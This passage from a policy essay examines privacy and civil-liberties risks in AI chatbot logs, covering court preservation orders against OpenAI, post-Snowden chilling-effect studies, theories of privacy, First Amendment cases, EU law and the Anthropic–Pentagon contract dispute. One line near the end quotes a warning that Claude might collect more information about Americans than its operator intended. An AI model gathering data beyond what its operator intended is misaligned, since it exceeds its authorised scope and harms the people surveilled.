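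OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The company still had to hold what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to 89 web domains that the publishers had chosen. Most were obscure news sites, but the list included dissenter.com and parler.com, the address of a social network popular with American conservatives. The order does not explain the choices, and the publishers were presumably looking for copied articles. Still, the order shows that a court can approve the preservation of chats from accounts selected by their affiliation.

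The publishers also wanted to read ChatGPT logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI had drawn a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, after removing identifying details. In a December 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) objected that she had also ordered it to give the logs to a second group of plaintiffs. Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he rejected the argument that they would invade users' privacy.

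In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, bringing the total to 108 million (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Nearly all of the conversations belong to people with no part in the lawsuit. There is no sign that the lawyers have searched them for anyone's opinions, and a protective order limits who may see them and for what purposes. But removing identifying details does not reliably make conversations anonymous.

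Deletion was not useless in this case. The sample of 20 million ended about six months before the preservation order began, so someone who deleted a 2023 conversation promptly had probably kept it out. Someone who waited until June 2025 had a copy stored instead. A user cannot know in advance which side of such a date they are on. Police requests to preserve an account's data can defeat temporary chats as well as deletion, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*

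In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of destroying evidence, among other things. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the newspapers who accused OpenAI of "making misrepresentations" for two years about its ability to search its logs and training data. Such accusations give AI companies a reason to delete less, whether or not they are right. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

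### Self-censorship under surveillance

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech, reading or inquiry because they fear being watched. The best-known studies of chilling effects concern June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting internet data on a vast scale. Because the news came suddenly, researchers could compare behaviour before and after it.

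Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney chose the articles using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security watches for on social media. Views had been rising before June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance began. They then dropped immediately by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the calculation, and continued to decline. Other groups of articles, including popular ones unrelated to terrorism, showed no similar change.

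The comparison groups make it unlikely that Wikipedia was simply losing readers. But interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and Penney had to exclude the article on Hamas because fighting in Gaza distorted its traffic. The available counts also omitted Wikipedia's mobile site, which was growing. Page views do not show why people stayed away, so some readers may have lost interest or gone elsewhere.

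Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar change in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, which used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble or embarrass them. After the disclosures, searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government fell relative to searches for other terms. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too. Google's data showed only relative popularity, so the researchers could not count the searches people had abandoned.

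Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) used search and browsing data from Microsoft and found that interest in privacy rose briefly, then returned to about its earlier level. This is compatible with the evidence that people avoided risky articles, because a person can do that without installing a privacy tool. Together, the findings suggest that some people changed what they looked up, but that most did little to protect themselves.

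Evidence about chatbot users is much thinner. Zhang and colleagues, in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), interviewed 19 users about what they told assistants. Some avoided certain tasks or removed sensitive details, while others accepted the risk because they wanted the help. Many misunderstood what happened to their data. Researchers can learn from interviews how people describe their caution, but not how many questions they never ask. After the news in June 2025 that OpenAI was keeping deleted chats, outside researchers could have done a study like Penney's if OpenAI published regular counts of ChatGPT conversations by topic, as Wikipedia publishes its page views.

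## The privacy and civil-liberties arguments

If Ruth cannot reliably hide who she is or what she thinks, her safety depends on what the holders of her records do. Privacy advocates therefore want laws, contracts or technology to restrict the holders. Their case rests on five premises:

1. Conversations with assistants record thinking that people would not publish.
2. Whoever holds the conversations can infer people's views and group membership.
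3. Holders, governments and laws change, so good intentions today do not settle what someone will do with the records later.
4. Individuals cannot reliably hide.
5. People who know this will ask and think less freely.

Advocates conclude that protection must bind the holder, because users cannot provide it for themselves.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim that people tell assistants things they would not publish is well supported, at least for private troubles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gives examples such as "how to get abortion pills" and "how to escape an abusive relationship", and compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary. Dash and colleagues found health information in the ChatGPT memories of about a third of the people they studied. Political views are rarer. Zaman and Garimella's model detected a political view in about one message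 in 200, using a rule that probably inflated the count. At that rate, someone who sends ten messages a day would still send about 18 political ones a year, and the argument holds even if most of the log is harmless.

The claim about inference is true only if it allows for errors. Models can often guess a person's party from what they write, but a search of a whole population for a rare group would mostly flag people who don't belong to it. This weakens the fear that a government could accurately pick out its dissenters. It weakens the case for protection much less, because a person wrongly labeled a dissenter may lose a job or a visa just as a real dissenter would.

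History supports the claim that the holders of personal data and the laws governing it change. Officials have used population registers and census returns against the people listed in them. Solove (2007), in *“I’ve Got Nothing to Hide” and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, describes how several airlines violated their own privacy policies by giving passenger records to federal agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Passengers sued Northwest Airlines for breach of contract and lost. The court held that "broad statements of company policy" do not generally create a contract, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read the policy.

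The likelihood of such a change is a matter of judgement, since nobody can calculate the probability that a particular government will turn against a particular group within ten years. The danger also depends on how long the records last. If a company actually deletes a chat after 30 days, the user is exposed only to changes within those 30 days. The law can also become more protective, as it did in *Chatrie*.

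Experiments give mixed support to the claim that individuals cannot reliably hide. Strangers find it hard to identify people who have published little, but the provider already has the user's account. A person can avoid the provider by running a model on their own computer, if they have a suitable machine and can do without the best assistants. The claim therefore holds for people who want to keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, who are most of the people the argument is about.

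The claim that people will ask and think less freely has the weakest support. EFF asserts that without privacy protections users "would be chilled", but cites no measurements. Studies of Wikipedia and Google found that some readers avoided sensitive subjects after the Snowden disclosures, but nobody has done a comparable study of assistants. Solove, who believes in chilling effects, concedes that it is often very hard to produce concrete evidence of them. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by half in roughly the year after the public learned that OpenAI was keeping deleted chats. That growth rules out a large drop in the use of assistants, but users could still be avoiding particular subjects, such as unions. Neither user counts nor page views can measure how freely people think.

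The conclusion still holds if the chilling effect is small, because people would still need protection against weaponisation. It would be weaker if hiding became easy, because the law could then leave more to the user. Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also requires a value judgement that free inquiry and the safety of people at risk justify the restrictions' financial cost and the loss of convenience and security.

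### Four conceptions of privacy

People who accept this argument disagree about what Ruth loses when she loses privacy. The most familiar answer is control, and the legal philosopher Charles Fried defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". Vitaly Shmatikov's course slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, present this alongside the legal scholar Ruth Gavison's definition of privacy as a limit on other people's access to a person. If Ruth tells a friend about her palpitations, she loses a little privacy in Gavison's sense, because she has given the friend access, but none in Fried's, because she decided who would know.

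Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, rejects both definitions. She argues that people mainly care whether information "flows appropriately", which she calls contextual integrity. Each setting has its own norms. According to the lecture slides *Contextual Integrity*, a norm specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. For example, it is appropriate for Ruth's doctor to send her test result to a heart specialist, even without asking her first, but not to the head of payroll. The ChatGPT users interviewed by Monteiro and colleagues reasoned in much the same way when they accepted the provider's use of an inference but objected to an advertiser's.

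Neil Richards, a law professor, argues in *Intellectual Privacy* (2008) that free speech depends on protecting the records of what people read, think and discuss in confidence, because people need to develop ideas in private before they have anything interesting to say in public. In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), he divides the theory into a normative claim, that free citizens should be able to make up their own minds about ideas of every kind, and an empirical claim, that surveillance "inclines us to the mainstream and the boring".

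Ruth's questions about the union fit this theory well. When she typed them at one in the morning, she was finding out what the rules were and perhaps still deciding what she thought. Her heart medication fits less well, because nobody needs to keep a prescription private to form beliefs. Danielle Citron and David Gray make a similar objection in *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, their reply to Richards, where they call intellectual privacy "too narrow and politically fraught" to organise policy around. They would limit any technology capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance, whatever it collects.

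The historian Quentin Skinner thinks the main loss is liberty. He draws on Roman law, which divided people into the free and the enslaved and defined a slave as someone in the power of a master. A slave with a kind master might do as he liked, but only by permission, which the master could withdraw at any time. Philosophers call this view of liberty republican, after earlier writers who used it against kings, and contrast it with the liberal view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them.

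Skinner applied the idea to surveillance in an interview with Richard Marshall, after the Snowden disclosures. He said that someone who reads his emails violates his privacy, but that he has already lost some liberty if they have the power to read them whenever they choose. He later told Biały, in *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian*, that technology companies hold a similar "silent power". Skinner thinks a company's promise never to use its records against people's interests does not address the problem, because the company could still decide to do so.

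### A log that nobody reads

Suppose OpenAI stores Ruth's union questions for ten years and then deletes them. During that time, nobody opens them and no program analyses them. Whether she has lost anything depends on which of the four conceptions one applies.

If privacy is control, whether Ruth lost any depends on whether she could have deleted the questions. She kept control if she could have erased them at any time, even if she never did, but she would have lost it if a court had forbidden OpenAI to delete them, as happened to other users in 2025, even though nobody read them. On Gavison's definition, she has probably lost no privacy in either case, because nobody used the access they had.

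Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity doesn't clearly settle whether an assistant should keep a ten-year log, because it compares a flow of information with established norms, and assistants are too new to have many. The log would be acceptable under a norm borrowed from medicine, where doctors keep records for years, but not under one borrowed from friendship, where people forget most of what they hear. The theory is much more helpful once somebody wants to pass the log on, because few people would think it appropriate for a hospital to receive the private questions its staff asked an assistant.

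Richards's argument from intellectual privacy depends on whether Ruth knows about the log. If she knows and stops asking about unions, she has lost something even though nobody was reading. If she does not know, the log cannot inhibit her, so the argument taken alone would imply that a watcher could do less harm by hiding the surveillance better. Richards avoids that conclusion by arguing that secret domestic surveillance programmes are illegitimate in themselves, and that surveillance also gives the watcher power. A government with files on its critics can blackmail them, or prosecute them selectively for offences unrelated to their politics.

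On Skinner's view, Ruth lost some liberty the day the log began, whether or not she knew. But republican theorists object to arbitrary power, and storing a log does not always confer it. If only Ruth had the key to an encrypted log, OpenAI would have no power over its contents. If OpenAI could open the log only under a court order that she could contest, its power would be limited. Republican theorists disagree about how much restraint is enough. Some think power stops being arbitrary once impartial rules constrain it, while others think it must also serve the interests of the people subject to it.

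Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that nobody can be fully free in this sense. Citizens can escape domination by their government only if together they have the power to resist it, but they could also use that power to dominate any individual. This is a good objection to complete non-domination as a goal, but not to reducing the power that one company or agency has over one person.

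The republican view best explains what is wrong with the unread log, because it concerns what the holder could do, whether or not Ruth reacts or anybody misbehaves. But it gives little help in measuring how serious the wrong is. Doctors and banks also hold records that could ruin people, and most people accept this. OpenAI's hold over Ruth, in a country where police need a warrant, is much less frightening than the Chinese state's potential hold over a Uyghur user of DeepSeek, though both count as power. Skinner accepts that security may justify some surveillance, provided that people know in advance what officials watch, why, and what penalties may follow, and that the watchers answer to Parliament.

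### Membership lists and *NAACP v. Alabama*

The best-known American case about hiding one's associations began in 1956, when Alabama's attorney general tried to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil-rights organisation, from the state. His official complaint was that the NAACP, a New York corporation, had not registered to do business in Alabama. He also accused it of supporting the boycott of Montgomery's segregated buses and of helping Black students who sought admission to the state university. A state court ordered the NAACP to hand over its records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. It eventually produced nearly all the other records, including the names of its directors and officers, but withheld the names of ordinary members. The court fined it $100,000.

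In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a fine imposed on the NAACP for refusing to disclose its members' names. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that the freedom to join with others to advance beliefs is part of the liberty the Constitution protects, and that a government can restrict this freedom without banning anything. The NAACP had shown, without dispute from Alabama, that members identified in the past had faced "economic reprisal, loss of employment, threat of physical coercion". Disclosure would probably drive members away and deter others from joining.

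Alabama replied that private citizens were responsible for the reprisals. Harlan answered that those citizens could act only after the state had used its power to expose the names. The state therefore needed a compelling reason, and it did not have one, because it wanted the names to help show that the NAACP was doing business in Alabama, which the organisation already admitted.

The right has limits. In 1928 the Court had let New York demand a membership list from the Ku Klux Klan. Harlan distinguished that case because the Klan used violence and intimidation and had refused to give the state any information about its local activities.

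A chat log can contain a membership list that no organisation compiled, such as the guest list for a union meeting that someone plans with ChatGPT. A demand for the accounts of everyone who asked about a march would produce something even closer to the list Alabama wanted. The argument from *NAACP* applies to such a demand, but the people on the list would find it harder to make. The NAACP knew about the order and could refuse on its members' behalf because, as the Court put it, the two were "in every practical sense identical". OpenAI has no such identity with its users and may decide that a demand is not worth fighting. If a court has ordered secrecy, the people named may never hear of it. The Constitution also restricts governments, not private employers, so it would not stop Ruth's hospital from compiling a list from its own accounts.

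People who sue over surveillance must also show that it injured them. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), which Richards discusses, people whom the army had watched during its surveillance of domestic political groups said that the surveillance deterred them from speaking and organising. The Supreme Court dismissed their claim because a "subjective" chill was not a sufficient injury. In 2013 the Court rejected a challenge to secret wiretapping because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone was listening to them. Richards points out that plaintiffs can challenge only surveillance they can prove, and that the government will not tell them they are being watched.

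The Court was more receptive in April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, for donors' names, addresses and places of employment (The Washington Times, 2026). He was investigating possible breaches of consumer-protection law, while the centres said that the state was targeting their religious views (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight*). According to a summary of the decision by Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, all nine justices agreed that the subpoena injured First Choice as soon as the state issued it, before any court had enforced it, because it would deter donors.

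The Court decided only that First Choice could bring its case in federal court, not that the subpoena was unlawful. In *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections, Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026), Ropes & Gray expects the ruling to matter to hospitals, universities and advocacy groups that hold data on members or supporters. The ruling would help AI users less, because First Choice had received the subpoena it challenged. A user who never learns that the government asked for her log is in the same position as the plaintiffs who lost in 2013.

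### Anonymous speech

The right to speak anonymously grew partly out of *NAACP*. In *Talley v. California* (1960), a case about leaflets calling for a boycott, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ban on handbills that did not name the people responsible for them. *The First Amendment Right to Political Privacy, Chapter 5* (2019) quotes the majority's reasoning that "fear of reprisal might deter perfectly peaceful discussions". Three justices dissented because Talley had offered no evidence that anyone would punish him, whereas the NAACP had proved that its members suffered reprisals.

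Thirty-five years later the Court went further. Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, signed "Concerned Parents and Taxpayers". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name and address, and the Court reversed the fine by seven votes to two, after her death. Stanford University's *Supreme Court Cases on Anonymity* lists the motives the majority accepted for staying anonymous, including fear of retaliation, worry about ostracism and a simple wish for privacy, so an author does not need to be in danger. The majority called the secret ballot perhaps the best example of a respected tradition of political anonymity. In a passage reproduced in the *McIntyre v Ohio Elections Commission Summary*, it described anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

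In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier by removing accountability. He had a point, since people who lie about a candidate or threaten a neighbour also prefer not to sign. But a court can order someone to name the author of a particular threat after seeing evidence of it, which is different from requiring every author to sign in case one does something wrong.

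Using an assistant can undo this protection even if no law requires signatures. If McIntyre had drafted her leaflet with ChatGPT, the leaflet would have been anonymous to readers, but OpenAI would have had a copy linked to her account. An official with the leaflet could ask OpenAI whose account it came from, much as agents in Maine asked who had typed a prompt about Sherlock Holmes. *Talley* and *McIntyre* do not directly forbid this, because nobody forced her to use ChatGPT or to identify herself to readers, but they give her lawyer a reason to argue that a judge should examine such a request with special care.

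### Who bears the risk

In a letter quoted by Solove, a newspaper reader who supported government wiretapping wrote that 99.99 percent of the population had nothing to hide. Even if that were true of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the other 0.01 percent would be 120,000 people.

The same disclosure can be trivial for one person and disastrous for another. If an official reads the letter in Ruth's log, Ruth may be embarrassed, but her sister may face deportation. A question about a same-sex relationship is unremarkable in Amsterdam but could send the person who asked it to prison in Kampala. Errors also affect some people more than others, because a model used to identify members of a minority is most likely to wrongly flag non-members who resemble them.

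Caution also does more harm to people at risk. A prosperous citizen who stops asking an assistant about immigration law can call a lawyer, but someone without papers may have nobody else to ask and may also have the most reason to fear a record of the questions. Skinner makes a similar point about dependence in the interview with Biały. He says that workers without a union and undocumented immigrants live at the mercy of employers who can dismiss them at will, so they avoid giving offence even when nobody has threatened them.

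Majorities usually decide how much privacy the law protects, and most of their members can expect no harm from surveillance. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the *First Choice* opinion that associational rights "carry special significance for political, social, religious, and other minorities". Which minorities need them depends on who governs. The NAACP needed protection from segregationists in Alabama, and a group opposed to abortion sought it from Democratic officials in New Jersey. Voters who let a government they trust search chat logs also give that power to later governments they may fear.

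People at risk do not all want the same thing. A woman whose former husband is threatening her, or a congregation that has received bomb threats, may benefit more than most people if a company reads alarming messages and calls the police.

### "Nothing to hide"

Many people respond to these worries that they have nothing to hide. The usual retorts, such as asking whether they have curtains, defeat only a weak version of this argument. In the stronger version that Solove reconstructs, a surveillance programme reveals a few particular facts to a few officials, or perhaps only to a computer. Those facts seldom embarrass law-abiding people, and criminals have no right to conceal their crimes. The loss of privacy is therefore small, while the gain in security may be very large. Judge Richard Posner added that a computer "is not a sentient being" and so cannot invade anyone's privacy, and that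 automatic sifting keeps people from seeing most private data.

Solove replies that the argument wrongly treats privacy as a way to hide bad things. People with nothing bad to hide can still be harmed, for example by what he calls aggregation, in which someone combines facts that reveal little separately. Ruth might not mind if a stranger knew that she had asked about overtime, or had palpitations, or had a sister with an immigration lawyer. But someone who knew all three could infer that she might be organising at work, might soon be off sick, and has a relative whom officials could use to pressure her.

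Another harm is exclusion, when people cannot find out what a file about them contains or correct its mistakes. Solove thinks Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man never learns the charge against him, describes this better than George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. People with nothing to hide can still be harmed by a false entry, or by a prediction about something they have not done yet. A further harm is secondary use, when someone uses information without consent for a purpose unrelated to the original one. Weaponisation is secondary use directed against the person the information describes.

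Posner wrote in 2005 about programs that searched for names, addresses and phone numbers, but a language model can read Ruth's whole log and write "probably supports the union" next to her name. An official can then learn the most sensitive fact in the log without opening it. Posner's argument still holds for people whose logs a program scans and discards without recording anything, although Skinner would say they too have lost some liberty.

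The law professor Ann Bartow complained that Solove's earlier account of privacy harms did not have "enough dead bodies". Solove answered that most privacy problems resemble pollution, in which many small acts by different people add up to serious damage. This is persuasive, but it establishes only that surveillance does harm, and Solove distinguishes denying that a problem exists from arguing that the benefits outweigh it. Someone who accepts his argument could still favour a surveillance programme that prevented enough murders.

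### Consent to the terms

Another objection is that users agreed to the collection and disclosure of their data. OpenAI publishes what it collects and when it discloses data. Nobody has to use ChatGPT, competitors offer different terms, and some models run on a home computer. Adults trade privacy for convenience whenever they use a loyalty card, and it would be patronising to forbid this because others would choose differently. Restrictions could also take away free services from people who are content to exchange their data for them.

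Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer privacy policies would not fix this kind of consent. It depends on people understanding everything relevant to their choice when they make it, and they cannot. When Ruth signed up, she could not have known what a later model would infer from her questions, what a court would order OpenAI to keep, or who would govern the country in ten years. The company did not know either. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, and Ruth's two colleagues and her sister gave none.

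Even valid consent to one use does not extend to others. Suarez and Mieczkowski take from *Chatrie* the principle that giving data to a company to use its service is not consent to give it to the government. The same reasoning applies to giving it to an employer. But if Ruth turns memory on, reads what it holds and keeps it because she likes the results, OpenAI does not wrong her by remembering that she works in payroll. Her consent justifies uses she can foresee and stop, but it is a much weaker justification for using the information against her.

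### Preventing violence and abuse

Some users describe crimes to assistants before or after committing them, and the company may be the only one able to notice. OpenAI's child-safety reports include material that police might never find otherwise. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, many people thought that OpenAI had put a dangerous user's privacy ahead of her victims' safety. On this view, a rule that stopped companies from reading or keeping conversations would protect abusers and killers for the sake of people who are in no danger. Richards concedes that, other things being equal, more security from crime and terrorism is good.

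This is a good reason to let companies look for specific acts and dangers, but not for them to keep everyone's conversations for years or for anyone to search those conversations for opinions. The Court drew a similar line when it treated the Klan differently from the NAACP, because evidence of violence justified demands that suspicion of an unpopular cause did not.

The line is harder to draw in practice. To find one threat, software has to examine millions of innocent conversations, and staff could later use the same software to look for something else. Privacy advocates who accept any screening must accept that somebody has the power Skinner objects to. They can still insist that the software look only for a short list of serious harms and keep nothing from the conversations it doesn't flag, and that outsiders be able to verify both. If a company secretly added "union activity" to the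 list, it could no longer justify the screening as a way to prevent violence.

### The usefulness of memory

An assistant's memory is useful to Ruth, and she would miss it. If the assistant knows about her heart medication, it can warn her about a cold remedy without being asked. If it remembers the rules of her payroll system, it can save her an hour of explaining them. People with poor memories or complicated illnesses may gain much more. Abdalla reports that participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion saw trade-offs between keeping data to make AI more accurate, personal and safe, and keeping less to protect privacy.

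A rule that binds the holder need not stop assistants from remembering their users, however. Ruth can want her assistant to remember her medication and still want the law to forbid her employer to read about it. Much of her profile also contributes little to the help she receives. The assistant can calculate her overtime without remembering her questions about dismissal. Kaneko and colleagues found that an assistant could stop offering unprompted guesses about its users, and so expose less about them, without becoming less helpful. Some conflict remains, because notes that would help an assistant understand Ruth would also help anyone else who obtained them. Reasonable people will settle this conflict differently, which is a reason to let users choose how much an assistant remembers, but not to let the holder choose what else to do with the notes.

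### The thin record of misuse

Perhaps the most serious objection is that the feared abuses have hardly happened. Nobody has documented an employer searching its staff's assistant logs for dissenters, or a government searching millions of conversations for people with opinions it dislikes. The American warrants that Suarez and Mieczkowski discuss each sought the chats of one suspect. The governments described in the companies' threat reports mostly watched social media. Strict rules have definite drawbacks, and legislators who act on imagined harms may damage a useful technology without preventing any real abuse.

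Defenders of the argument reply that this sort of abuse is hard to see. A worker passed over for promotion does not learn that somebody read her prompts, and secrecy orders can keep government demands hidden for years. The record also covers only about four years, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If a country like the United States could expect one serious abuse of chat logs per decade, occurring at random, it would have a 67 percent chance of seeing none in the first four years. If only half of such abuses ever became public, the chance of no publicly known abuse in that time would be 82 percent. So although the record so far is good evidence that abuse is not constant, it does little to show that abuse will stay rare.

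Someone could use secrecy to excuse the lack of evidence for almost any fear. The reply is more convincing here because governments and employers have misused similar records, and because the main obstacles are shrinking quickly as what people write becomes cheaper to read and easier to interpret. The lack of documented misuse may also be partly due to existing protections, such as OpenAI's insistence on a warrant, which would be a reason to keep them.

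The limited evidence of abuse should still affect how much people are prepared to give up for protection. Shutting down assistants' memory or banning all safety review would be hard to justify as a way to prevent an abuse that nobody has yet documented. Precautions that are easy to adopt and reverse need much less evidence, especially if they have to be in place before the abuse occurs. For example, a new limit on how long companies may keep conversations would not protect people whose last ten years of conversations a hostile government had already obtained.

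## Laws, contracts and technical designs that limit misuse

A legislature can forbid the holder of Ruth's log from using it against her, the holder can promise not to, or engineers can build the assistant so that the holder never has a readable copy. Any of these may be enough while OpenAI wants to protect her and nobody interferes. They protect her differently when a court orders OpenAI to hand over the log, when another company buys it, or when the holder no longer wants to keep its promise.

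### Inferred opinions in European law

The GDPR generally forbids companies from processing data "revealing" a person's political opinions, religious beliefs or union membership. The exceptions include explicit consent and information the person has plainly made public. A company that guessed Ruth's politics from her questions about overtime could argue that the questions reveal nothing, because she never stated a view.

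The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 2022, in case C-184/20. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but it can reveal a person's sexual orientation. The Court held that data that indirectly reveals a protected fact gets the same protection as a direct statement of it. The GDPR lists political opinions alongside sexual orientation, so the reasoning should cover them too.

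In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, which would help people whom a model mislabels. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole collection under the prohibition, which would cover most long chat logs.

These rulings, read literally, could cover almost everything people type, because a model can find some hint of the author's politics in most of it. A rule that broad is hard to comply with, but a rule limited to stated opinions would leave out the guesses that language models have made easy. A leaked draft of the European Commission's 2025 plan to simplify digital law contained such a limit, but the Commission dropped it before publishing the proposal.

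Two cases against Austria's postal service show how hard these rights can be to enforce. The service had estimated which political parties millions of Austrians were likely to favour, for use in targeted advertising. The data-protection authority fined it €18 million in 2019, but a court annulled the fine on procedural grounds. One man sued for €1,000 because he was offended by the party the service had linked him to. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that he had to prove some harm beyond the violation itself, though the harm did not have to be serious.

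If a company sells its logs, the GDPR applies to the buyer as it did to the seller. It restricts governments much less. A separate EU directive lets police process data on political opinions when strictly necessary, and the GDPR does not cover national security. A European intelligence service looking for dissenters would answer mainly to its own country's law and the European Court of Human Rights. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. California's privacy law gives extra protection to data on union membership, but most state privacy laws do not list political opinions as sensitive.

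### The AI Act's ban on biometric sorting

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. Neither this ban nor the act's ban on inferring emotions at work covers the words people write. A company would break the ban on sorting people if it estimated from footage of marchers' faces who was left-wing, but not if it drew the same conclusion from what they had typed to ChatGPT. A lawyer could argue that writing style is biometric, since the act's definition includes behaviour and style can identify an author, but that would stretch the definition well beyond the act's own examples.

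The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly postponed other parts of the act and left this ban unchanged. Parliament and the member states then wanted to add a ban on AI that makes fake sexual images of real people, but not one on inferring opinions from text.

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring could apply to some misuse of assistant profiles. It covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or by known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics, if the score leads to treatment that is disproportionately unfavourable, or to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The systems need not use biometric data. A housing office that refused flats to people whose chat logs suggested disloyalty would probably break the ban. But the ban depends on how someone uses the score, so an official who compiled a list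 of dissenters and had not yet acted on it might not have broken it. The act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

### A legal privilege for chatbot conversations

American law protects a few relationships, such as those with a lawyer or a therapist, by keeping what people say in them out of court. Two rulings from February 2026 differ on how far any such protection extends when someone uses an AI assistant to prepare for a lawsuit.

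Bradley Heppner, a financier charged with fraud in Manhattan, used Claude to work through his possible defences and shared the resulting documents with his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents on devices they had seized. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to the authorities. He also refused to apply the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to do the work.

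Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco in Michigan without a lawyer when the company demanded records of how she had used ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request. He treated her preparation for the case as work product, which is legally protected. A person normally loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Typing it into ChatGPT was not such a disclosure, because he regarded ChatGPT as a tool and not a person.

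The rulings differ partly because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers and worked without their instructions. But the judges also disagreed about whether people give up the secrecy of what they type into a company's assistant. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* concludes that the law on this is unsettled. It adds that no privilege covers the provider's own records, and that an opponent could demand an ordinary person's chats in a divorce or an employment dispute.

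Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a new privilege for conversations with AI. Supporters can point out that the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in 1996 because patients will not speak frankly without one, and that people now tell assistants much the same things. Opponents can reply that an assistant has neither a therapist's duties to the patient nor a licence to lose. A broad privilege could also help AI companies withhold evidence from people who sue them.

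Even a strong privilege would do little for Ruth. It would stop a lawyer from using her words in court, but it would not stop OpenAI's staff from reading them, her hospital from searching a work account, or a government from identifying dissenters it did not plan to put on trial.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also use a contract to limit what customers do with its model. Anthropic tried this with the US Defense Department. Their dispute was about using Claude to analyse information about Americans, not about access to Claude users' conversations.

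American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring all the department's AI service contracts to permit "any lawful use". Gates (2026), in *Legal Report*, puts the deadline at 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On February 24, Hegseth gave it three days to drop them. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke a wartime production law to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company.

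Much of the disagreement was about whether the word "lawful" offers enough protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an email to the department that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, the data that agencies buy from brokers was less dangerous when analysts had to read it themselves. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its operator intended.

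The Pentagon's supporters answer that elected officials and the law, not suppliers, should decide what the military may do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That worry is reasonable for a weapon in the middle of a war. It is less persuasive for domestic surveillance, where delay is usually less dangerous and mistakes harm the citizens the military is supposed to protect.

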